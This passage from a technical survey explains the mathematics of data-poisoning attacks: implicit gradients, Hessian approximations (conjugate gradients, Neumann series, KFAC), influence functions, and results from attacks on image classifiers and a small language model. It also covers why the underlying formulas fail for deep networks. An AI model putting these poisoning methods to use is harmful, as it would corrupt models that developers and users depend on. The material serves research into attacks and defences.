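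If we treat the loss before the attack as a fixed reference, the attacker in Wen and colleagues' formulation maximises the learner's own training loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters is zero after training, by the stationarity condition, so the implicit part of the attacker's gradient vanishes. Only the direct effect of the poisoning point remains, which is $(f(x_c) - y_c)\,w$ for a squared loss with a factor of one half. Computing it requires no Hessian or response Jacobian. However, Wen and colleagues write the gradient as the implicit part alone, which would be zero for an exactly trained model.

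The dispute does not overturn the earlier results, which used error on separate test data. The house-price table shows how much the choice of objective matters, and an attacker who wants bad predictions would more naturally use a validation set.

### A cheaper attack on linear classifiers

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, raised a more basic objection, which is that an attacker on a linear classifier may not need the bilevel problem at all. Biggio was also the lead author of the 2012 attack. Their alternative puts each poisoning point where examples of one class are most common, and gives it the label of another class. To find such places, it estimates the density of the class $y_t$ at a point $x$ from the attacker's own examples:

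$$P(x \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

where the $x_i$ are the attacker's $N$ examples of that class and $h$ is the average distance between them. The attack climbs this function by gradient ascent. It never trains a model and needs neither the victim's training data nor its parameters.

To shorten the search further, they build each poisoning point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and optimise only the weights. Fifteen examples were enough for MNIST, so the attacker adjusts 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 30 examples were enough, which replaces 3,072 pixel values with 30 weights.

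For the comparison, they used the 2012 attack on linear SVMs and its later adaptation to logistic regression. They took two pairs of classes from each image collection and trained on 400 MNIST digits or 300 CIFAR-10 photographs. The times below are for generating 100 poisoning points for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10, and the ranges cover both pairs and two strengths of regularisation:

| Victim | Data | Bilevel attack (seconds) | Density attack (seconds) |
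|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | MNIST | 123–168 | about 11 |
| SVM | CIFAR-10 | 40–116 | 6–7 |
| logistic regression | MNIST | 261–460 | about 11 |
| logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 6,386–17,789 | 7–9 |

The longest bilevel attack took almost five hours. Averaged over five runs, the density attack lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularisation. It also did more damage than flipping the labels of random examples, which may lie in sparse regions where they have little effect.

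This is strong evidence that the standard gradient attack isn't worth its computing time against small linear classifiers. It is weaker evidence about the bilevel problem itself. Every point that the density attack produces is also a permitted solution of the bilevel problem, so the true optimum must do at least as much damage on the validation set. Where the density attack does more damage, the gradient search probably stopped at a poor local optimum. Cinà and colleagues also map the attacker's objective for a two-dimensional example, and the best position there is far from the dense region that their method picks. Someone looking for the worst case could run both attacks, or start the gradient search from the density attack's points.

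The density attack also aims only to cause as many errors as possible. It cannot target a particular model, as Mei and Zhu's attacker does, or hide a trend with the smallest possible edits. For attacks on particular test examples, Cinà and colleagues point to other heuristics that avoid the bilevel problem. They leave nonlinear classifiers to future work. The case for the density attack is weaker for those classifiers, because a flexible model can fit a few mislabelled points without changing its predictions elsewhere.

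The table also shows that the bilevel attack's running time depends heavily on the victim. On CIFAR-10, attacking logistic regression took more than 100 times as long as attacking the SVM. A likely reason is the size of the linear system. For the SVM, that size depends only on the number of margin vectors, at most a few hundred here, whereas the logistic model's Hessian has more than nine million entries.

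## From 2017: computing the gradient without inverting the Hessian

The implicit gradient contains the inverse of the Hessian, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, forming the Hessian takes time of order $np^2$, inverting it takes time of order $p^3$, and storing it takes memory of order $p^2$. Even for a small network with 450,000 parameters, the Hessian has about $2 \times 10^{11}$ entries, which take up about 810 GB at four bytes each. Inverting it takes roughly $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or two and a half hours at ten trillion operations per second.

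Two papers from 2017 describe how to avoid inverting the Hessian. Muñoz-González and colleagues explained the methods but judged them inadequate for neural networks. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used such methods to poison an image classifier with changes too small to see.

### One linear system

The indirect part of the implicit gradient is a product of three factors: the mixed derivatives, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the validation loss. The attacker may multiply them in any order. Starting from the left means computing the response Jacobian, which takes one system of $p$ linear equations for each feature of the poisoning point, or 784 systems for an MNIST image. Inverting the Hessian first amounts to solving $p$ systems, one for each parameter. Starting from the right takes only one:

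$$\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right) v = \nabla_w L, \qquad \nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L - \left(\frac{\partial \nabla_w \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} v.$$

In the ridge regression example, the Hessian was $7$ and $\nabla_w L$ was $-3/7$, so $v = -3/49$. Multiplying by the mixed derivative $15/7$ and changing the sign gives $45/343$, as before. Since $v$ does not depend on which training example the attacker wants to move, solving for it once is enough to compute the gradients for any number of poisoning points in the same trained model.

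The system still contains the Hessian, but some solvers use a matrix only by multiplying it with vectors. A Hessian-vector product does not require the matrix itself. For a small number $h$,

$$\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right) z \approx \frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w^* + hz) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w^*)}{h}.$$

Unlike the finite differences discussed at the start, the right-hand side needs no retraining, only two gradients of the training loss. Pearlmutter's 1994 algorithm computes the product exactly, in time proportional to that of one gradient. The attacker can handle the mixed derivatives in the same way, by taking the dot product of the training gradient with the fixed vector $v$ and differentiating the resulting number with respect to $x_c$. The attacker then needs to store only a few vectors of length $p$ or $d$.

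### Conjugate gradients and the Neumann series

If $H$ is the Hessian and $g = \nabla_w L$, the vector $v$ that solves $Hv = g$ also minimises $\frac12 v^\top H v - g^\top v$, because the gradient of this expression is $Hv - g$. Gradient descent would find the minimum, but slowly if the expression curves much more in some directions than in others. The conjugate gradient method chooses each direction so that a step along it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. It needs one Hessian-vector product per step and, without rounding errors, would reach the exact solution in at most $p$ steps. A good approximation often takes far fewer.

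The Neumann series is a matrix version of the geometric series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

With $h = 0.5$, the sum $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$ approaches $1/h = 2$. For matrices, the series is $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$, and it converges if the curvature lies between 0 and 2 in every direction. If the curvature is too large, the attacker can scale the loss down, which does not move its minimum. To apply the series to $g$, the attacker starts with $v = g$ and repeatedly replaces $v$ with $g + v - Hv$. Each repetition adds one term and requires one Hessian-vector product.

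Computing each exact Hessian-vector product requires a pass over the whole training set. Koh and Liang instead use a random version of the Neumann recursion, developed by Agarwal and colleagues, which estimates each product from a single training example. They average several runs to reduce the noise. On a logistic classifier for MNIST with 7,840 parameters, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, even though the total of 50,000 steps is less than the number of training images (55,000).

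### Conditioning, damping and unfinished training

Both solvers have trouble with flat directions. Suppose that a Hessian has a curvature of 0.5 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and that $g$ has a component of 1 in each. The components of $v$ are then as follows:

| Method | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| exact solution | 2 | 100 |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 1.998 | 9.6 |
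| Neumann series, 100 terms | 2.000 | 63.4 |
| exact solution with damping of 0.1 | 1.67 | 9.1 |

Ten terms are plenty for the steep direction but recover less than a tenth of the flat component. Recovering 99% of the flat component would take 459 terms.

The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 50 here. If the condition number is 10,000, the Neumann series may need about 46,000 terms to reduce the error to 1%, while conjugate gradients need about 265 steps by the standard bound.

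*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) measured this effect on linear regression with 100 random training examples. (A hypergradient is the gradient of an outer objective.) With 10 parameters, ten steps of conjugate gradients approximated the inverse with an error below 0.1%, and 50 terms of the Neumann series had an error of 0.01%. With 500 parameters, the errors were 8% and 14%. At that size, a series of only three terms had an error of 80%, worse than the 49% from ignoring the curvature and replacing the inverse with a multiple of the identity matrix. One hundred examples cannot determine 500 parameters, so the loss was flat in at least 400 directions, apart from a tiny amount of damping. Neural networks also often have more parameters than training examples.

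Damping, the constant added to the diagonal of the Hessian, also speeds up both solvers by lowering the condition number, but the attacker then solves a different system. In the table, damping of 0.1 has almost the same effect on the flat direction as stopping the series after ten terms.

This loss may especially hurt an attacker, because parameters move furthest in the directions where the training loss is flattest, and strong damping or early truncation suppresses these directions most. In their image attack, Koh and Liang observed that the gradient changed training images along directions in which the data vary little, causing the model to overfit in those directions.

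Stopping training before the gradient is exactly zero introduces another error. If the training loss has curvature of at least $m$ in every direction and its gradient has length $\varepsilon$ where training stops, the parameters are at most $\varepsilon/m$ from the minimum. Similarly, if the approximate solution $v$ of the linear system leaves a remainder $r = g - Hv$, then $v$ is at most $\lVert r\rVert/m$ from the exact solution.

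Pedregosa's *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* (2016) showed that the attacker can solve both problems roughly at first, but must solve them more precisely in later steps. Under smoothness conditions and with an invertible Hessian, the error in the implicit gradient is proportional to the tolerance of the two solvers. The search still converges to a stationary point if the tolerances over all steps have a finite sum, as they do when the tolerance at step $k$ is $0.1/k^2$. Muñoz-González and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a neural network precisely enough for this, so they differentiated through the training steps instead.

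### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depends on each observation. Koh and Liang used them to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They start by giving one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. With $\ell(z, w)$ for the loss on that example and $\bar H$ for the Hessian of the average training loss, the stationarity condition becomes

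$$\nabla_w \Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i, w)\Bigr) + \epsilon\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} = -\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^*).$$

This is the example's influence on the parameters. Deleting the example means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula estimates the effect of deletion without retraining.

To estimate the effect of changing an example from $z$ to $z_\delta$, they take the weight away from the old version and give it to the new one:

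$$\Delta w \approx -\frac1n \bar H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla_w \ell(z_\delta, w^*) - \nabla_w \ell(z, w^*)\bigr).$$

Let $z$ be the poisoning point, and let $\delta$ be a small change to its features. The difference of gradients is then approximately the mixed derivatives times $\delta$, so

$$\Delta w \approx -\frac1n \bar H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial \nabla_w \ell}{\partial x_c}\,\delta.$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the response Jacobian, because $n\bar H$ is the Hessian of the summed training loss and only the poisoning point's own loss contributes to the mixed derivatives. Multiplying this matrix by the gradient of the validation loss gives the implicit gradient. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu, who did not mention influence.

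The version with a difference of gradients does not require $\delta$ to be small, so an attacker could apply it to words or labels, which cannot change gradually, though Koh and Liang did not test this. It is accurate only if the example has little weight in the training set. In the ridge regression example, moving the poisoning point from 1 to 3 lowers the trained slope by 0.44. The derivative predicts a fall of 0.61, and the difference formula predicts 0.94 because it leaves out the change in the Hessian from 7 to 15. With ten copies of each clean point, the slope falls by 0.159, and the difference formula's prediction of 0.183 is closer than the derivative's 0.111.

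Koh and Liang checked the deletion formula by removing examples and retraining. The formula's predictions closely matched the results for logistic regression. For a support vector machine, the predictions failed when the calculation used the hinge loss directly, because the hinge has a kink. Replacing the hinge with a slightly rounded version, in the influence calculation only, raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95. Smoothing the loss this way is a simpler alternative to the KKT system of the 2012 attack.

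They also tested a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. It had only 2,616 parameters, and its training had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping of 0.01, the correlation was 0.86. We can't infer much about larger networks from one this small, and Rosser and colleagues, whose 2026 attack appears below, say influence functions are often inaccurate for modern networks.

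### Changes too small to see

For their attack, Koh and Liang used Inception v3, which was already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They froze all its layers except the last and trained that one to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Training only the last layer is the same as training a logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. The inner problem was therefore convex, and its Hessian was small enough to invert directly. The attack still had to differentiate through the frozen layers to find how each pixel affects the features.

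The attacker picked one test image and tried to make the classifier get it wrong. At each of 100 iterations, the attack moved every pixel of a training image by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the implicit gradient, and then retrained the last layer. A projection kept the image so close to the original that both were identical when rounded to the usual 8 bits per colour. The label stayed correct. Of 600 test images, the clean classifier got 591 right, and the attack on these succeeded as follows:

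| Training images changed, out of 1,800 | Test images then misclassified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 590 of 591 |

Each success required its own poisoned training set. In another run, a single altered image changed the predictions for 16 of the 30 photographs of one dog.

The 2012 attack on digits visibly blurred the images, so this is a large improvement, due partly to the frozen layers. In pixel space, the image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in feature space it moved by about the average distance. A defender who looked at the features could therefore notice the change. The most effective training images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a photograph that contained both a dog and a fish.

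If the learner stores its images with 8 bits per colour, rounding removes the poison completely. The experiment shows how sensitive the last layer can be to its training data, but a real attacker would have to make larger changes or supply images at higher precision.

### From hyperparameters to whole networks

When all the layers are trained, the training problem is no longer convex and $p$ can run into the millions. The first encouraging results came from hyperparameter tuning. In 2019, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, who also learned a synthetic training set, truncated the Neumann series after a few terms and tuned millions of hyperparameters for networks with millions of weights. A rough implicit gradient can evidently be good enough to lower a validation loss.

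This is weaker evidence for poisoning. Someone who tunes hyperparameters also runs the training, so they can adjust both together and keep the resulting network. An attacker supplies the data but does not control the training, so the poison must still work when the victim retrains from different random weights.

Lu, Kamath and Yu addressed this harder problem in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). Their method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), avoids retraining the network after each change to the poison. Instead, the learner and attacker alternate gradient steps, with the learner lowering the training loss and the attacker raising the validation loss. The attacker uses the total gradient, which is the implicit gradient computed at parameters that are still changing. To measure the damage, the researchers then train a new network on the finished poison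 and test its accuracy.

### Compressing the Hessian layer by layer

Liao and colleagues repeated this attack in 2026 with a different way of handling the Hessian. They used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up the training of networks. KFAC makes three simplifications:

1. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the curvature of the network's own outputs and so never has negative curvature.
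2. It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers.
3. It describes each layer by two small matrices. $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the layer's inputs $a$, and $B$ is a similar average over the gradients at the layer's outputs.

The third step would be exact if the inputs and the gradients were statistically independent. To multiply a vector by the approximate inverse, the attacker arranges the vector's entries in a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the layer's weights and computes $B^{-1}VA^{-1}$, which doesn't require an iterative solver. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 450 outputs has 450,000 weights. The full Hessian takes up 810 GB, but $A$ and $B$ together have about 1.2 million entries and need less than 5 MB.

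In the poisoning experiment, the attacker added 3% of poisoned data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, and the time each attack took:

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | TGDA with Hessian | TGDA with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 1.5 | 2.8 (0.7 hours) | 5.4 (0.4 hours) |
| fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 (7.3 hours) | 4.0 (3.2 hours) |
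| convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.2 | 2.0 (21.5 hours) | 3.4 (6.2 hours) |

KFAC made the attack faster and stronger. On the fully connected network, the attack with KFAC raised the error rate from 2% to 6%, whereas flipping labels had almost no effect. The gain on logistic regression is surprising because that training problem is convex and has only a few thousand parameters. Hessian-vector products can therefore give a nearly exact gradient if the solver runs long enough, and KFAC's approximation cannot be more accurate than that. KFAC probably did better there because the other method's solver stopped early, or because the search with KFAC happened to reach a better local optimum.

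The damage to the convolutional network is modest, and a network with 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weak. Liao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a deeper network, to 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They left it out of this experiment but used it to test "unlearnable examples", which are training images with changes too slight for people to notice that make a model trained on them perform badly. The bilevel attack with KFAC lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 42% and took 3.8 hours. A simpler method, which alters the images to minimize the training loss and so leaves the network little to learn, lowered it to 33% in under half an hour.

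Their largest model was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, whose full Hessian would fill about 48 million GB. The task was to find weights for training examples with unreliable labels, which uses the implicit gradient in the same way as poisoning does. On the TREC collection of questions, the whole procedure took 33 minutes and reached 63.7% accuracy with KFAC, compared with 77 minutes and 62.8% with three steps of conjugate gradients, and 145 minutes and 61.5% with ten terms of the Neumann series. Accuracy varied by more than a point between runs, so KFAC's clear advantage here is speed. All three methods were much more accurate when training only BERT's last layer, with KFAC reaching 77.6%. Liao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is more stable with fewer parameters. This may also have helped the attack on the last layer of Inception.

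### Infusion

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used Koh and Liang's formula again but trained the whole network. They computed $v$ with EK-FAC, a refinement of KFAC that corrects the size of the curvature in each direction. Their attacker knows a model similar to the victim's and can edit a few existing training examples, but not their labels.

The main experiment used a small residual network (a network whose layers add corrections to their input) and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker chose a test image and a target class, such as a photograph of a car that the network should call a ship. The attack had four steps:

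1. Train the network for ten epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Use influence functions to find the 100 training images with the greatest potential to help the attack.
3. Change their pixels in 50 small steps along the implicit gradient, without retraining in between.
4. Go back to the network as it was after nine epochs and train it for one more epoch on the edited data.

They repeated this for 200 test images, with each of the ten classes as the target. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 cases, by 23 percentage points on average. The network predicted the target class in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% after. The first figure is exactly 10% because the ten targets for each image included the class the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 cases, the attack changed the prediction to the target 547 times (30%).

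Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Replacing the same 100 training images with copies of the test image, labelled as the target class, did more damage than the edits. This attack needs no gradient, but the attacker must control the labels, and a person would easily spot the copies.

The main weakness of the evidence is the last step of the procedure, in which the victim starts from the attacker's own nearly finished network and trains on the poisoned data for one epoch. When Rosser and colleagues started the retraining earlier, the effect generally shrank, and they concede that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run. Edits computed for the residual network sometimes worked on a plain convolutional network, and vice versa, but the transfer was weak.

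The results were weaker still on text. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the last 64,000 children's stories used to train a language model with 8 million parameters, trying to make it write one animal's name in place of another. The probabilities usually shifted in the intended direction, but the target word became more likely than the original in only about 0.1% of positions. Words are discrete, so the attack had to round its edits to real words, which changed about a tenth of each edited story and often left it garbled.

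In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) described Infusion's reliable effects as confined to vision settings, which agrees with what Rosser and colleagues report about their own attack. Luo and colleagues also found that changing the weight of examples selected by influence functions had weak and inconsistent effects in four language models. Replacing the responses in those examples worked much better, but they wrote the new text themselves and used the gradient only to choose where to put it.

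### The cost that remains

Memory no longer prevents anyone from computing an implicit gradient for a network with 100 million parameters, and solving the linear system takes a manageable amount of computation. If a solver takes 100 steps and each step's Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two passes through the training data, the total is about 200 passes, which is comparable to one training run for many image classifiers. KFAC reduces this further but introduces an error that is hard to measure on a large network, because the exact answer is not available for comparison.

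Retraining now takes more compute than calculating the gradient. The standard attack loop trains the model to a minimum after every step, so 100 steps on a network would require 100 full training runs. TGDA and Infusion avoid most of this retraining. TGDA computes its gradients at parameters that have not converged, and Infusion takes all 50 steps at the original network's parameters. Both therefore depend on the poison having a similar effect on a network whose training took a different path. So far, attacks on whole networks have lowered accuracy by a few points or worked after a single epoch of retraining, while the strongest result, success on 590 of 591 test images, comes from a model with one trainable layer.

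## Why the optimality condition fails to describe deep networks

Even when computed exactly, the implicit gradient of a deep network can mispredict the effect of the poison. The formula assumes that the learner trains until the gradient of its loss is zero, stops where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and returns to the same solution when the data change slightly. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

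Researchers check the formula by changing the training data, retraining the network and comparing the result with the prediction. Most delete one training example at a time and use Koh and Liang's deletion formula, which contains the same inverse Hessian as the implicit gradient.

### Training that stops early

People who train networks often stop before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The effect on the response is easy to calculate for the loss $\frac{h}{2}(w-a)^2$, where $a$ stands for the data and $h$ is the curvature. Gradient descent that starts at $w = 0$ and takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ ends at

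$$w_T = \bigl(1 - (1-\eta h)^T\bigr)\,a.$$

The minimum is at $w = a$, so the implicit formula gives a response of 1. With $\eta = 1$ and 100 steps, the actual response is 1.00 if the curvature is 0.5, but only 0.63 if it is 0.01.

A more accurate solver makes this error worse. In the flat direction, a Neumann series of 100 terms gives 63% of the exact inverse's answer, and that smaller value is correct for a victim who takes 100 steps. The exact inverse's answer is correct for a victim who trains forever. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, point out that for any quadratic loss, truncating the series after a given number of terms is equivalent to stopping gradient descent after the same number of steps. To use this equivalence, the attacker would have to know when the victim will stop.

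Unfinished training also makes the tests hard to interpret. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained a ResNet-50 (25.5 million parameters) on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They chose two test images and, for each, the 50 training images with the greatest predicted influence. They then deleted these one at a time and trained for two more epochs. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was below 0.15 for both test images. However, two more epochs on the complete data set changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. The low correlation is therefore as much evidence of a problem with the retraining test as of a problem with the formula.

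### Flat directions and negative curvature

If training stops early, the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian then has negative eigenvalues, and the formula can give the wrong sign. Take the loss $-0.005w^2 - xw$, whose curvature in $w$ is $-0.01$. If the attacker increases $x$, gradient descent pushes $w$ up, but the formula gives $dw/dx = -100$.

Damping corrects the sign of the response only if it exceeds the size of the negative curvature, and a smaller amount makes the wrong-signed response larger. If the curvature is $-0.01$, damping of 0.009 leaves a curvature of $-0.001$ and a response of $-1{,}000$. Damping of 0.011 gives $+1{,}000$ and damping of 0.02 gives $+100$, so the sign and size of the response depend on the damping the attacker chooses.

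The Gauss-Newton matrix, which KFAC also uses, avoids negative curvature but can still be flat in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) says that usually networks have many equally good solutions, training stops at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary, and the original formula is undefined because the Hessian is singular or has negative eigenvalues. Enough damping always makes the formula computable, but the result may not describe what the learner does.

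### Two weights and one equation

Suppose that a model has two weights and a single training equation, $w_1 + w_2 = a$, where the attacker controls $a$. The learner minimises $\frac12(w_1 + w_2 - a)^2$. The stationarity conditions for the two weights are the same equation, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{da} + \frac{dw_2}{da} = 1.$$

The responses could be $1/2$ and $1/2$, $3/4$ and $1/4$, or $10$ and $-9$. All four entries of the Hessian are 1, and it has no inverse because the loss does not change when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount.

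Gradient descent does settle on one answer. The slope of the loss is $w_1 + w_2 - a$ for both weights, so every step changes them in proportion to their learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Training ends when the two changes add up to the amount missing at the start. If the starting weights are $u_1$ and $u_2$, then

$$w_1 = u_1 + \frac{\eta_1}{\eta_1+\eta_2}\,(a - u_1 - u_2), \qquad \frac{dw_1}{da} = \frac{\eta_1}{\eta_1 + \eta_2}.$$

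With equal learning rates the response is $1/2$. With rates in the ratio 3 to 1 it is $3/4$. The damped formula, with damping $\delta$, gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1+\delta & 1 \\ 1 & 1+\delta \end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix} = \frac{1}{2+\delta}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},$$

which tends to $1/2$ for each weight as $\delta$ shrinks, whatever the learning rates. The Hessian and the mixed derivatives do not contain the learning rates, so no calculation based on them alone can give $3/4$.

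An attacker who relies on the damped formula can miss the direction of an effect as well as its size. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the prediction for a validation input where the model outputs $w_1 - w_2$. According to the formula, changing $a$ has no effect on this output. With rates in the ratio 3 to 1, the derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is actually $1/2$, and with the ratio reversed it is $-1/2$.

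Where training ends also depends on the starting weights. For $a = 1$, a learner that starts at $(0, 0)$ with equal rates ends at $(1/2, 1/2)$, while one that starts at $(1, 0)$ already fits the data and stays there. A network with more parameters than training examples has many such flat directions, and the optimiser and the random starting weights determine where training ends.

### Starting from scratch or from the last solution

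Vicol and colleagues use the term "cold start" for retraining from the original starting weights after each change to the data. A warm start continues from the previous solution. If the training loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence, both methods reach the same solution. If many solutions fit the data, the two methods can reach different ones even after a tiny change to the data.

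Consider a model with the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and one training example at $(1, 0)$ with the target 1. Gradient descent from zero gives the weights $(1, 0)$. Suppose an attacker moves the example to $(1, \epsilon)$. The old weights still fit it perfectly, so a warm-started learner keeps them, and the damped formula also gives a response of zero. A cold-started learner finds the solution nearest to zero, $(1, \epsilon)/(1+\epsilon^2)$, whose second weight has a derivative of 1 with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. An attacker who uses the damped formula to change the prediction at $(0, 1)$ would get a gradient of zero and give up, although the attack works against any victim who retrains from scratch.

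A warm start can also make the data look more powerful than they are. If the example jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the warm-started learner ends at $(1, 1)$ and fits both the old and the new position, whereas a victim who sees only the final example ends at $(0, 1)$.

Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this on a larger scale with dataset distillation, which searches for a few synthetic examples that can replace a large training set. They trained a linear classifier on one or ten synthetic images while adjusting the images to lower its loss on 10,000 real MNIST digits. The accuracy on the real digits was as follows:

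| Procedure | One synthetic image | Ten synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| cold start at every step | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| warm start throughout | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| warm start, then retraining on the final images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

The warm-started classifier learned from every version of the images it saw. A new classifier trained only on the final images did little better than chance. The classifier is linear and its training problem is convex, so the cause is that the problem has many solutions, not that the loss is non-convex.

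TGDA and Infusion both risk finding poison that works only on the network used in the search. The damage figures for TGDA come from newly trained networks, so this doesn't inflate them. But TGDA's search may have selected such poison, which may be one reason for the modest results.

### Random order and large changes

Even when the starting weights are fixed, the result of training depends on the order of the data, which most training programs shuffle. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. The first image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and two other common methods selected inconsistent sets of important examples when the researchers shuffled the data.

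Two examples can have the same average effect over many training runs and still differ in how much they matter to an attacker. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one whose removal raises it by a full point in one run out of ten. An attacker who gets one chance would prefer the reliable effect, but one who can poison many victims and needs only one success would prefer the rare large effect. They therefore measure influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether the example was in the data. A single derivative cannot express this because it describes only one run.

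The formula is also local, so it is reliable only for small changes to the training data, while attackers often alter many examples at once. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the error from assuming a linear response rose sharply when they deleted larger shares of the training data, and that the gap between warm and cold starts also grew.

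### The fragility results of 2020

Basu and colleagues began with a network even smaller than Koh and Liang's, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly and rule out solver error. They trained a network with one hidden layer of five neurons on the Iris flower dataset for 60,000 steps. They then deleted influential examples one at a time and retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained weights.

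With weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97, which compares only their order. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and with damping of 0.001 the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Replacing the exact inverse with the random Neumann method made little difference, although the gap grew with depth. In this experiment, the formula failed mainly because its assumptions did not hold, and only slightly because the solver was approximate.

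On larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the most predicted influence on it. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
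| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The small networks at the top have higher correlations with weight decay, but VGG13 and ResNet-18 have slightly higher correlations on CIFAR-10 without it. Each entry rests on one test image and 40 retrained networks, so small differences mean little. The choice of test image also mattered a great deal. For an image with a typical loss, LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.28 instead of 0.83.

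Basu and colleagues also repeated Koh and Liang's MNIST experiment. The predictions were good for the most influential training images but much worse for those ranked lower. This is less of a problem for attackers, who can choose which examples to poison and would naturally pick the most influential ones.

### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae and colleagues accepted that the predictions disagree with retraining but disputed the conclusion. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and split the disagreement into five parts:

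1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained network.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from unfinished training, because the retrained network also improves in ways unrelated to the deletion.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
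5. The solver error comes from approximating the inverse.

They measured each part by how far it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The scales differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, medical records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
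| fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| two-layer language model, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The solver contributes little in any row. For these networks, better methods for inverting the Hessian would have barely improved the prediction of retraining.

Bae and colleagues then asked which training problem the damped formula does describe. Let $w_s$ be the weights where training stopped, $f(x_i, w)$ the network's output for example $i$, and $z$ the example to delete. For a squared loss, the problem is to minimise

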